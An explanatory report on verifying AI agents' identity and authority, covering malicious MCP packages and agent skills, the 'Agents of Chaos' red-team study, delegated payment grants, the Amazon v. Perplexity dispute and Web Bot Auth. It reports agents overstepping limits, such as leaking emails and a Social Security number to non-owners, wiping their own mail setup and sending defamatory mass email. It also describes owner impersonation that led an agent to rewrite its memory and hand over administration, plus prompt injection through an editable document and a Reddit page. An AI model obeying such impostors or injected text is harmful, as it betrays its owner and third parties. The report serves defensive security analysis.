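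Names in directories can also become outdated. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) checked four directories and found 1,379 links to servers that no longer existed. An attacker who took over one of these addresses could offer a malicious server while the directory still displayed the original maintainer's name.

Postmark now publishes its server on npm as `@activecampaign/postmark-mcp`. ActiveCampaign is Postmark's parent company, and npm lets only the holder of the `@activecampaign` prefix publish under it. Users can check for the prefix, but it does not stop anyone from taking a similar name without it. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, described an npm package called mcp-server-postgres. The package imitated an official database tool whose real name has a prefix, and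 it sent out the name of the user's computer on installation.

### The change in version 1.0.16

Even a perfect check of the name on 15 September could not have shown what was in the software that arrived on 17 September. Many users always ran the newest version, a practice *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes as common, so they received the blind-copy line without doing anything.

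Version pinning prevents this by keeping a computer on one exact release until somebody chooses another. A developer who had pinned 1.0.15 would have kept a counterfeit but harmless program. But anybody who first installed the tool after 1.0.16 came out would have pinned a version that stole mail, and the thefts went undetected for longer than the harmless period had lasted. A waiting period might have worked better. Koi's report came eight days after the malicious release, so a company that accepted only releases at least two weeks old would have avoided the theft. A waiting period works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime, and it can delay urgent security fixes.

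Signed build provenance addresses a different gap, between the source code that developers write and the package that users install. The build service that turns the code into the package can sign a statement of exactly which source code it used. Docker (2025) applies a similar idea in its catalogue of MCP servers by tying each server it builds to a specific recorded version of the source code.

If Postmark's users had accepted only a package built from ActiveCampaign's GitHub repository, the counterfeit would have failed, because the counterfeiter could not add code there. Users can also use provenance to catch a borrowed name if they know the right repository. But the counterfeiter could have supplied genuine provenance for their own repository, even with the malicious line visible in the code.

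Someone would still have had to read the code. Snyk found that the blind copy was the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so a reviewer who compared them would have had a good chance of noticing the unexplained outside address. A thief could make such a line harder to notice by hiding it in a much larger update. Koi says that its automated system flagged version 1.0.16 and that no traditional security tool would have done so. Koi sells that system, so its claim about other tools needs independent support.

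The MCP registry does not do this review. Its versioning rules require a unique version label for each publication and forbid later changes to the entry, and the registry normally marks the newest version "latest". If the counterfeiter had registered 1.0.16, the registry would have recorded it accurately and presented it as the version to use. ANS would have given the new version a new name, also accurately. Both systems would also have relied on the publisher to be honest about version numbers, but in Snyk's listing, release 1.0.18 identifies itself as version 1.0.0 to every agent that connects.

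The registry's maintainers made this choice deliberately. One of them, Antanavicius, told the security company Socket that they were "delegating source-code level concerns to package registries" and postponing any scanning of their own. Here the package registry was npm, which carried the malicious releases for about a week.

Pinning helps even less with a remote server. The server runs on its operator's machines, so the operator can replace the software without the user downloading anything. The registry confirms that a publisher controls the server's name, but according to the Model Context Protocol publishing guide, it does not confirm that the publisher controls the remote address in the entry.

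Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often registered servers change. He collected the whole public registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised to agents, and 40.6% had done so silently. More worryingly, 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registered name, and MCP does not notify installed clients of such a move. Most of these changes are probably routine maintenance, but a user could not tell whether a company had changed its hosting provider or a thief had taken over the entry.

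A registry entry also does not show that a server works. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 npm-based servers at random and tried to connect to each. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange, and 37.5% never started. Afsar also compared the servers' tool descriptions and found no near-copies by different authors. This is weak evidence that counterfeits are rare, because a sample of 400 would seldom include both an original and its copy.

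### Malicious skills

Counterfeiters have found more opportunities in the marketplaces for agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent reads when it needs to do a particular kind of task. An attacker can put malicious code in the programs, like the code in postmark-mcp, or write the attack into the instructions.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary enormously. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's figure of more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, or roughly 20% of the skills there. That implies a total of only about 4,000 skills. Wider searches found far lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious skills by their behaviour. For *MalSkills* (2026), two researchers manually reviewed the 620 skills their detector had flagged and rejected 220 of them. *Detecting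 Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separately counts skills that hide an attack inside apparently useful functions.

| Search | Skills searched | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82, hidden attacks only | 0.06% |

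These shares are closer to minimums than to estimates of the whole, because the researchers could confirm only what their detectors had flagged. The counts also depend on how researchers count copies. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, counting a skill again if it reappeared under a new author. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 from ClawHub and traced most to a few large campaigns.

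The marketplaces already scan for malicious skills, with mixed results. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that scanners marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory as suspicious. A warning on nearly half of a marketplace's skills does little to help customers choose. The scanners also miss attacks, since 262 of the 400 malicious skills confirmed for *MalSkills* came from these three marketplaces.

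Verified names might help here. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributed 54.1% of the malicious activity it observed to a single actor, who used templates to impersonate brands in bulk. A marketplace that reserved each brand's name for its owner would have made this impersonation harder. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills once the researchers reported them, but removal is a small setback for an attacker if a new account is free and the same skill can go up again under another author's name.

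## Agents that obeyed a false owner

In February 2026, researchers deceived AI agents about who was giving them orders, and one agent let a stranger rewrite its memory and take over its administration. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

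The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI model to chat, email, long-term memory and computer controls. Each had its own always-on virtual machine and communicated with people and other agents mainly through the group chat service Discord. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's owner set it up and could change its permissions, so the owner was both its operator and its principal.

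The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

Only two of the eleven case studies in Shapira and colleagues' paper depended on a false identity. In most of the others, people who did not own the agent just asked it for what they wanted. The agents Doug and Mira ran commands and listed files for non-owners. Another agent, Ash, gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Jarvis refused a researcher's direct request for a Social Security number in an email, then revealed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. Ash also wiped its own email setup to protect a researcher's secret, but the message remained on the mail provider's server.

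In other cases, two agents told to answer each other kept replying for at least nine days, and about ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed a mail server. After Ash published a researcher's name without consent, the researcher used the agent's apologies to extract larger and larger concessions, until Ash agreed to leave the chat server. In the two cases that involved no attack, Moonshot's service cut off Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects, and Doug taught Mira to download research papers.

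Better proof of identity would have done little to protect the owners in these cases, because the agents obeyed people who never claimed to be the owner. The agents needed a rule about which requests to accept from anyone else.

### The stranger called Chris

Ash's owner was called Chris. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused, saying that such requests should go to the owner. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was not Chris's and refused again.

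The researcher, still using the name Chris, opened a new private channel where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or to its own record of suspicion. Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the messages and checked nothing else. It began preparing to shut itself down when the researcher ordered it to. Shapira and colleagues report that the researcher also got Ash to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, change its name and reassign administrative access.

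Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026), published alongside the study, records two complete rewrites of Ash's memory file on 11 February, ten minutes apart. By then the agent was named Amber, and it became Ash again only in a separate recovery session. The attacker replaced the contents of at least this file as well as destroying them. That may be worse than deletion, since an owner would soon notice that an agent had no memory, while an agent with false memories might keep working under its new orders.

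The stranger's user ID did not match the owner's in either channel. Ash could check the ID against earlier messages in the first channel, but had nothing to check it against in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, much as the payment agent in the invoice example needed the supplier's name in advance. But a stored ID works only on Discord, and Ash could edit its own instructions, so an attacker who persuaded it in another way could replace the ID. It would be safer to put the check in ordinary software that the agent cannot change.

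Another researcher later also posed as Chris, to harm a third party's reputation. She told Ash that a named man was trying to hurt Chris and ordered it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes members of the lab were asking her about the message.

One attempt at impersonation failed, but the agents relied on a flawed check. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe it. They asked for confirmation on Discord and treated the reply from Andy's account as proof that the email was false. A thief who had stolen the account would have given the same answer, and the real owner would then have had no way to convince the agents. To verify such a claim, an agent needs a second channel that does not depend on the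 account in doubt.

An identity registry would not have stopped the attack on Ash. Ash was a legitimate agent with a known owner, and the attacker knew which agent it was. ANS could have proved Ash's identity to the attacker, but Ash needed proof that its orders came from Chris. If Chris had held a private key and Ash's software had required his signature on every important order, the attacker could not have issued such orders just by using Chris's display name.

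### Limits of the experiment

The study shows that these failures can happen but does not measure how often. Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples, as security testers usually do, and did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to pose as an owner and failed before one succeeded. That attempt targeted one agent running on one model, so it does not show whether Doug or Mira would have resisted the same trick.

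The agents were also more exposed than they should have been. In the web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their setup, which they call "homebrewed", did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. OpenClaw's developers do not intend its agents for use by several people, and they advise against giving untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. The results therefore may not show how a carefully installed OpenClaw agent would behave. But an agent that answers customers or handles incoming email has to deal with strangers, so it cannot follow advice to keep them away.

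### Hijacked agents with valid credentials

An attacker can also manipulate an agent without posing as its owner. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The document stayed on a website where the researcher could edit it, and the researcher later added "holidays", each with its own instructions. On one of them, Ash sent emails to try to trick another agent into shutting down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people on it from the server, including members of the research team.

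This is prompt injection through a document. The original paper reports only that Ash complied. According to the web version, Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Even an agent that usually refuses may not stop an attacker who can keep trying.

Ash would have passed any identity check throughout the attack. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 technical, legal and industry sources, call this problem "puppeteering". An agent's credentials remain valid when injected text takes it over mid-task. Its signatures are correct and its model matches the recorded fingerprint, but it now acts for the intruder. Existing identity systems cannot detect this change of control, so they give nobody a reason to revoke the credentials. If the agent then copies secrets from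 a database, it can still prove that it had permission to open the database.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should show its current condition, such as its workload and context, as well as proving its identity, each time it deals with another agent. In tests on a blockchain trial network, the procedure took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees. It could expose an agent that exaggerates what it can do. It is less promising against prompt injection, because an agent could pass the check and then read a malicious web page.

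American officials heard similar concerns at a NIST workshop in May 2026 that drew more than 400 participants, according to ExecutiveGov. Participants warned that monitoring networks and identities may miss prompt injection, and that disconnecting one computer may not stop a compromised agent, since it can reach many other services. Their recommendations included containing such agents through their permissions and revoking their credentials.

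If nobody can reliably tell when an intruder has taken over an agent, it makes sense to limit in advance what the intruder could do with it. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Ash had almost the opposite, with unlimited control of its machine.

### A grant from a person to an agent

Delegated authorization applies least privilege to agents that act for someone else. A known person gives a known agent signed permission to do specific things for a set time, and can withdraw that permission. The service that receives the permission enforces its limits.

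South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. Their proposed credential identifies the agent and the user, lists the agent's permissions and carries a signature that others can check. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the system behind the screen where users can allow an app to read their calendar, and on OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the user is.

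South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight. The user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within a budget. Keeping to the budget would then depend on the AI model, which might make a mistake or follow an injected command. They would instead have a booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit. An attacker might still get the agent to try to spend more, but the booking service would block the payment.

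The permission should also identify the agent separately from its user. If an agent logs in with the user's own credentials, the service cannot tell which one is acting, and the agent can do everything the user can. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has proposed "on-behalf-of" tokens to prevent this. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token and receives a new token that names both.

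### Up to $200 at one shop for one day

Suppose Maria wants her agent to buy running shoes. She opens her payment company's app, proves who she is and gives the agent permission to spend up to $200 at shop.example.com in the next 24 hours. The company records the permission with Maria's identity, the agent's public key and a serial number she can use to cancel the permission, then signs the record.

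When the agent finds the shoes, it signs the order with its private key and sends it to the shop along with the grant. The shop checks both signatures and the expiry time, and checks that the grant includes its own name. The payment company then checks that Maria has not cancelled and that enough money is left.

The last check requires a running total. If Maria's agent has already spent or reserved *S*, the company should approve a new purchase of price *x* only when *S* + *x* ≤ $200. A limit on each purchase would not be enough, because four purchases of $150 would all pass and cost her $600. Even a running total can fail if two orders for $150 arrive together and the company's computers check both before recording either. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money in a single step that no other order can interrupt, and only then issuing a payment credential that works once.

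The grant stops some attacks completely, caps the losses from others and has no effect on the rest.

| Attack | Effect of Maria's grant |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the grant but lacks the agent's private key | Blocks the purchase |
| An injected command tells the agent to pay another shop | Blocks the payment |
| A stranger with Maria's display name orders a $1,000 purchase | Blocks the purchase |
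| A thief steals both the grant and the private key | Limits the loss to what remains of the $200 |
| An injected command makes the agent buy gift cards at the right shop | Limits the loss to what remains of the $200 |
| Maria approves a look-alike shop by mistake | Limits the loss to $200 but does not reveal the fraud |
| An injected command makes the agent send Maria's home address to a stranger | No effect |
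| An intruder uses the agent's other permissions to delete her files | No effect |

The cap also limits what an agent can spend if it exceeds its mandate without any attacker. But it stops protecting Maria if she keeps renewing it. If her app automatically issued a new $200 grant every day, an intruder who went unnoticed for 30 days could spend $6,000.

Maria could prevent the gift card fraud by approving the exact order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol supports this. According to *Provable Authority*, the protocol records the user's permission in signed "mandates" and ties them to the contents of the transaction with a hash, so a changed order no longer matches the mandate. But each order Maria has to approve reduces the work the agent saves her.

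She could approve only unusual purchases. Under an OpenID Foundation standard for this, the agent asks the identity provider for permission, and the provider sends a request to the user's registered phone. An intruder who controls only the agent cannot answer it. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the requests that autonomous agents would generate. A person who receives dozens of requests a day would probably start approving them without reading them.

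Data is harder to protect than money. Jarvis had to read its owner's emails to manage his mailbox, so a tighter limit on reading would have stopped it from doing its job. A rule limiting who it could send their contents to would have been more useful, but a broad task may need many such rules. South and colleagues suggest translating a user's ordinary instructions into precise access rules that people can audit. This would make the rules easier to write, but a mistranslation could still grant too much access, so someone should check them before signing.

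In Ash's case, a few narrow rules would have prevented most of the damage. If its machine had required Chris's signature for a shutdown, a change of administrator or a rewrite of its core files, the impersonator's requests would have failed in every channel. The defamatory emails would have been harder to prevent, because Ash had a legitimate reason to send email. A limit on the number of recipients would have reduced the harm but not prevented it.

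Delegated authorization needs a reliable way to identify the agent, since the grant must name the right key. A registry could provide this, but Maria's payment company could also do it without a public registry by recording the agent's key when she first connects the agent to her account, much as a bank records a customer's phone. Neither method restrains a criminal operator, who can sign any grant he likes for his own agent to use on his own accounts.

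### The state of delegation in 2026

Several parts of this system already exist. Besides Google's mandates, *Provable Authority* describes a protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe that standardises how agents check out, and one from Visa that authenticates agents to merchants. Visa's protocol helps a shop recognise Maria's agent, but the shop would still need something like a mandate to learn what she has allowed the agent to buy.

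Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth works well when one person delegates to one agent, but poorly when that agent passes part of the work to another. Maria's agent might give a courier's agent permission to spend $20 of the $200 on arranging delivery. That permission should be narrower than the one Maria gave, and the courier's agent might pass on a still smaller part of it. Each service should be able to trace the permission back to Maria. No standard in production allows this for a long chain. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so they cannot always determine whether a step has narrowed or widened them.

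Work on these problems is at an early stage. In April 2026, an individual proposal to the IETF for authenticating agents and linking them to their owners still had only "TODO Security" in its security section. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper that listed authorization and prompt injection among its five areas of interest but offered no guidance on implementation. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST now plans a task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment.

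Existing software can also undo careful limits on an agent's permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that postmark-mcp used, supports a newer version of OAuth. However, Otsuka and colleagues note that once an agent logs in to an MCP server, it can use every tool there without a separate check for each. If the server offers one tool that reads invoices and another that pays them, an agent that needs only the first also gets the second. One proposed remedy puts a checkpoint in front of each tool to test every action against a written policy before the action takes effect. This could stop a hijacked agent from making forbidden payments, but not harmful ones that the policy allows.

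Faster revocation would help once somebody has noticed an attack. An OpenID Foundation protocol for continuous access evaluation lets the organisation that issued a permission notify other services as soon as the permission is withdrawn, so they do not keep accepting it until it expires. This matters for agents that work for hours or days without supervision.

Many organisations have not taken the first step of giving each agent its own credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, secret codes that work much like passwords. If ten agents share a key, cutting off a hijacked one also cuts off the other nine, and the organisation's records may not show which agent did the damage.

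## Amazon, Perplexity and the agent that did not announce itself

Amazon has been fighting the AI company Perplexity in court since November 2025 over an agent that shops on Amazon through its users' accounts. The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet. Amazon knows which company makes the Assistant and whose account it is using, because the customer has logged in. But Amazon cannot tell from the browser's requests whether the customer or the agent is shopping. Amazon insists that Perplexity disclose this, and Perplexity has refused.

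### Shopping through the customer's browser

According to an appeals court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window when a user asks it to find something on Amazon. It sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then loads the pages and clicks the buttons.

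*Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post by the former Mozilla engineer Eric Rescorla on his blog Educated Guesswork, explains that an agent of this kind can use the same passwords and cookies as the user. Cookies are small pieces of data that a site uses to recognise a returning visitor. The browser adds these credentials when it contacts the site, so the company that supplies the AI model does not need to see them. The site does not have to build anything for agents, so an agent does not technically need the site owner's permission.

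### Amazon's complaint and Perplexity's answer

The companies' dispute began before Comet's release. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before the lawsuit, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) states that Amazon warned Perplexity before the browser's release that its AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

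In its complaint, Amazon alleged that the Assistant labelled its traffic as Google Chrome to look like a human customer, although Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves. Amazon also argued that criminals could hijack the Assistant to reach customers' private data, and that customers who used it would lose the personalised shopping experience that Amazon had spent decades developing.

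Perplexity answered that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, if a customer may compare kettles and buy one, so may the software they choose to do it. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, saying in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with".

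Perplexity has a point about the advertising. Many searches on Amazon return sponsored products, and an agent can ignore them and rank the rest by what its user wants. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. The complaint about lost personalisation is weak. As Rescorla observes, customers send Comet to Amazon deliberately, so they have chosen to do without the personalisation.

The security complaint has more substance. The browser company Brave showed that hidden instructions on a Reddit page could let an attacker take over a user's Perplexity account and steal email from their Gmail when the user asked Comet to summarise the page. On Amazon, a similar attack could order goods for the attacker or post fake reviews, and the instructions could be hidden in a product photo on the site. But Rescorla doubts that this risk explains the lawsuit, since flaws in ordinary browsers allow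 equally bad attacks and simple card fraud is easier.

Disclosure would not prevent a hijacking, because a hijacked Assistant would carry the same label as before. But it could help Amazon limit the damage, for example by asking the customer to confirm an agent's order to a new address. That is probably the best argument for making agents identify themselves. Amazon also wants to be able to refuse them.

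### Rogue to the site, loyal to the user

The Assistant doesn't fit well into any of the five kinds of rogue agent. Its maker is known, and when it works properly, it does what the customer asked. Amazon still treats it as an intruder because Amazon never agreed to deal with it.

This disagreement is older than AI agents. Website owners generally want a browser to show a page as they designed it, advertisements included, while users may want it to block the advertisements or translate the text. Browser engineers have mostly sided with users, and their technical term for a browser is "user agent". Rescorla, who shares their view, cites an internet standards document titled "The Internet is for End-Users".

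Amazon prefers to compare shopping agents to middlemen such as food delivery apps, which its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The Assistant resembles a delivery app in that a company runs part of it for profit and could influence what thousands of customers buy. It also resembles a personal secretary, since it uses one customer's account on that customer's instructions, and neither comparison settles what Amazon owes it.

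Whether Comet acts in its users' interests is also in dispute. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* describes a proposed class action from November 2026, in which two users allege that Comet kept recording the addresses of websites they visited after they had switched off a setting meant to stop this. The allegation is unproven, and Perplexity had not responded when CNA reported the suit. If the allegation is true, Comet was working for Perplexity against its users' wishes, and they could not have learned this by verifying its identity.

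### The rulings so far

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to stay out of those accounts and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. But the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

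Chesney had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The federal law forbids accessing a protected computer without authorization, so the appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

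On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the Assistant, so Perplexity does not access Amazon directly. Perplexity also does not gain access by using the Assistant as a tool, because it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself cannot violate the law, because the law covers access by a person.

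The judges also considered that Amazon's interpretation could have exposed its own customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. The same law defines a crime, so courts must read its unclear passages in the defendant's favour. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, took the decision as support for his view that Chesney's order was "shockingly poor". That seems harsh, as Chesney had called the question close and no federal appeals court had yet considered it.

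Perplexity's victory was narrower than its slogan about users' rights, because the Ninth Circuit did not hold that an agent has every right its user has. The court left open claims under other laws, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* notes that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. A customer who has agreed to those terms could therefore break them by sending an agent, even without hacking anything.

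Amazon asked for a rehearing. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry association supported the request, arguing that the decision left unclear when the operator of an agent must answer for the agent's actions. The worry is reasonable, because if the customer is the one who accesses the shop, a company might try to make the customer responsible for its agent's mistakes there too. The Ninth Circuit rejected the request on 10 September.

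Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August decision assumed that those servers never contacted Amazon's. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in the latest ruling, issued by 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, without deciding whether Amazon will win them.

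### Amazon's treatment of other agents

On 20 September, the evening before it amended its complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent used passwords from secure storage without being able to see them.

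Amazon evidently had some way to recognise Muse without its cooperation, so sites can sometimes detect hidden agents. But a method that works against one agent may fail against another or block some human customers by mistake.

Agents that announce themselves have not fared better. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's openly labelled agent that fetches live information for ChatGPT users. If an honest label leads to a refusal, agent makers have a strong reason not to use one. Amazon had also asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined, so a better label would probably only have let Amazon block Muse sooner.

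### Labels that anyone can copy

The label in this dispute is the User-Agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. Rescorla gives a recent example from Chrome, which includes Chrome's name but also terms associated with Firefox and Safari. Some websites search the string for a familiar name and disable features if they do not find one, so browser makers include their rivals' names to keep pages working. A new browser has the same reason to copy Chrome's string, so Comet's use of it is weak evidence that Perplexity intended to deceive. Perplexity's refusal to label the Assistant separately after Amazon asked is much stronger evidence.

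Any programmer can change the string, and nothing checks that it is accurate. A data thief's program can use the name ChatGPT-User as easily as the Assistant can pass for a person using Chrome. A website that admits ChatGPT-User by name would also admit the thief's program, and the site's owner might then blame OpenAI for what the thief did. Websites can compare a visitor's network address with a list that the agent's maker publishes, but this works only for agents that run on the maker's own servers, and the Assistant's requests come from its users' homes and offices.

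Perplexity had already been in a similar dispute with Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites and filters out unwanted visitors. In August 2025, Cloudflare said it had set up new websites that told all crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to keep out, and that Perplexity's service still described the sites' contents when asked. Cloudflare alleged that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity used an undeclared one labelled as Chrome to fetch the pages, and it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

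Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused a crawler, which gathers pages in bulk, with an assistant that fetches a page because a user has asked about it. It also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from an unrelated browser service. Cloudflare's experiment is good evidence that something fetched the forbidden pages for Perplexity's answers, but it helps less in deciding whether fetching a page for one user counts as crawling. That is much the same question as whether the Assistant shares its user's right to shop.

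### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth replaces the unverified label with a signature. Suppose a company runs a shopping agent on its own servers and controls the domain agents.example.org. It creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a file at a standard location on that domain, where any website can find it.

When the agent requests a page from shop.example.com, it uses the private key to sign selected parts of the request, including the shop's name and the signature's expiry time. It attaches the signature and a list of the parts it covers. It also adds a Signature-Agent header with the address agents.example.org, where the shop can find the public key to check the signature.

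The shop, or a network company working for it, fetches the public key or uses a saved copy, then checks that the signature is valid and has not expired. If a scraper writes "agents.example.org" in its request but lacks the private key, the check fails. A dishonest shop could not forward the agent's request to another shop either, because the signature covers the name of the shop the agent meant to visit.

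Resending a copied request to the same site is harder to rule out. The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that Cloudflare recommends signatures that last about a minute, but that the company does not check whether each contains a number never used before. Someone who obtained a signed request might therefore be able to resend it during that minute.

After an agent passes the test, the site still has to decide whether to admit it, limit it to, say, ten pages a minute, charge it or turn it away. Like an ANS certificate, the signature is not evidence of honesty, and the fraudster with the look-alike domain in the invoice example could also pass. Proof that the customer approved a purchase would have to come from delegated authorization.

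Web Bot Auth does this without a central registry of agents, because each operator publishes its own key. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes adding a card on which an operator states its identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. Because the operator fills in the card itself, a site would have to trust the stated purpose, but it could check the stated request rate against the requests it receives.

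### Standards work and adoption

Web Bot Auth has advanced further at the IETF than ANS has. Its main draft began as *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written by an engineer at Cloudflare and another at Google. An official working group took it over in August 2026 and issued its own version, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), in September. The draft builds on a finished standard for signing web requests, but it may still change. The working group is also late, as its main specifications were due for review by the IETF's leadership at the end of April, according to the same explainer.

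Companies began signing agents' requests before the standard was finished. During 2025, OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent, and Cloudflare and Akamai, another large network company, began checking such signatures for the websites they serve. Amazon's cloud business introduced signing for agents that run in its hosted browser. This helps those agents identify themselves to other companies' websites, even though Amazon keeps agents out of its own store.

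Payment companies have begun approving agents themselves. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, with Cloudflare as a partner. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to a shop, so the shop can tell that it has come to buy something rather than copy the catalogue. Mastercard has adopted the same kind of signature for its Agent Pay programme, which also registers agents. In these schemes, a company that shops already deal with examines the operator, a check that a key on a domain cannot provide. But the schemes also let that company exclude an operator.

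### The objection about gatekeepers

Digital Watch reports that critics fear Amazon's rules could protect it from competition, and that Perplexity calls the rules gatekeeping. A similar objection applies to signed identity in general. A small developer can easily buy a domain and publish a key, but will find it much harder to persuade thousands of websites to accept that key. Most site owners will not investigate every agent maker, so they will probably rely on a list or a default setting from a network company.

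Cloudflare's record shows how much a default can matter. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company routes more than 16% of global internet traffic, and that in July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers unless a site's owner had permitted them. It also introduced a system for charging crawlers. If a company in this position accepted only signatures from well-known operators, a newcomer's signature would be valid but commercially useless. Google's position also matters because one of its engineers helped write the draft and the company makes both a dominant browser and its own agents.

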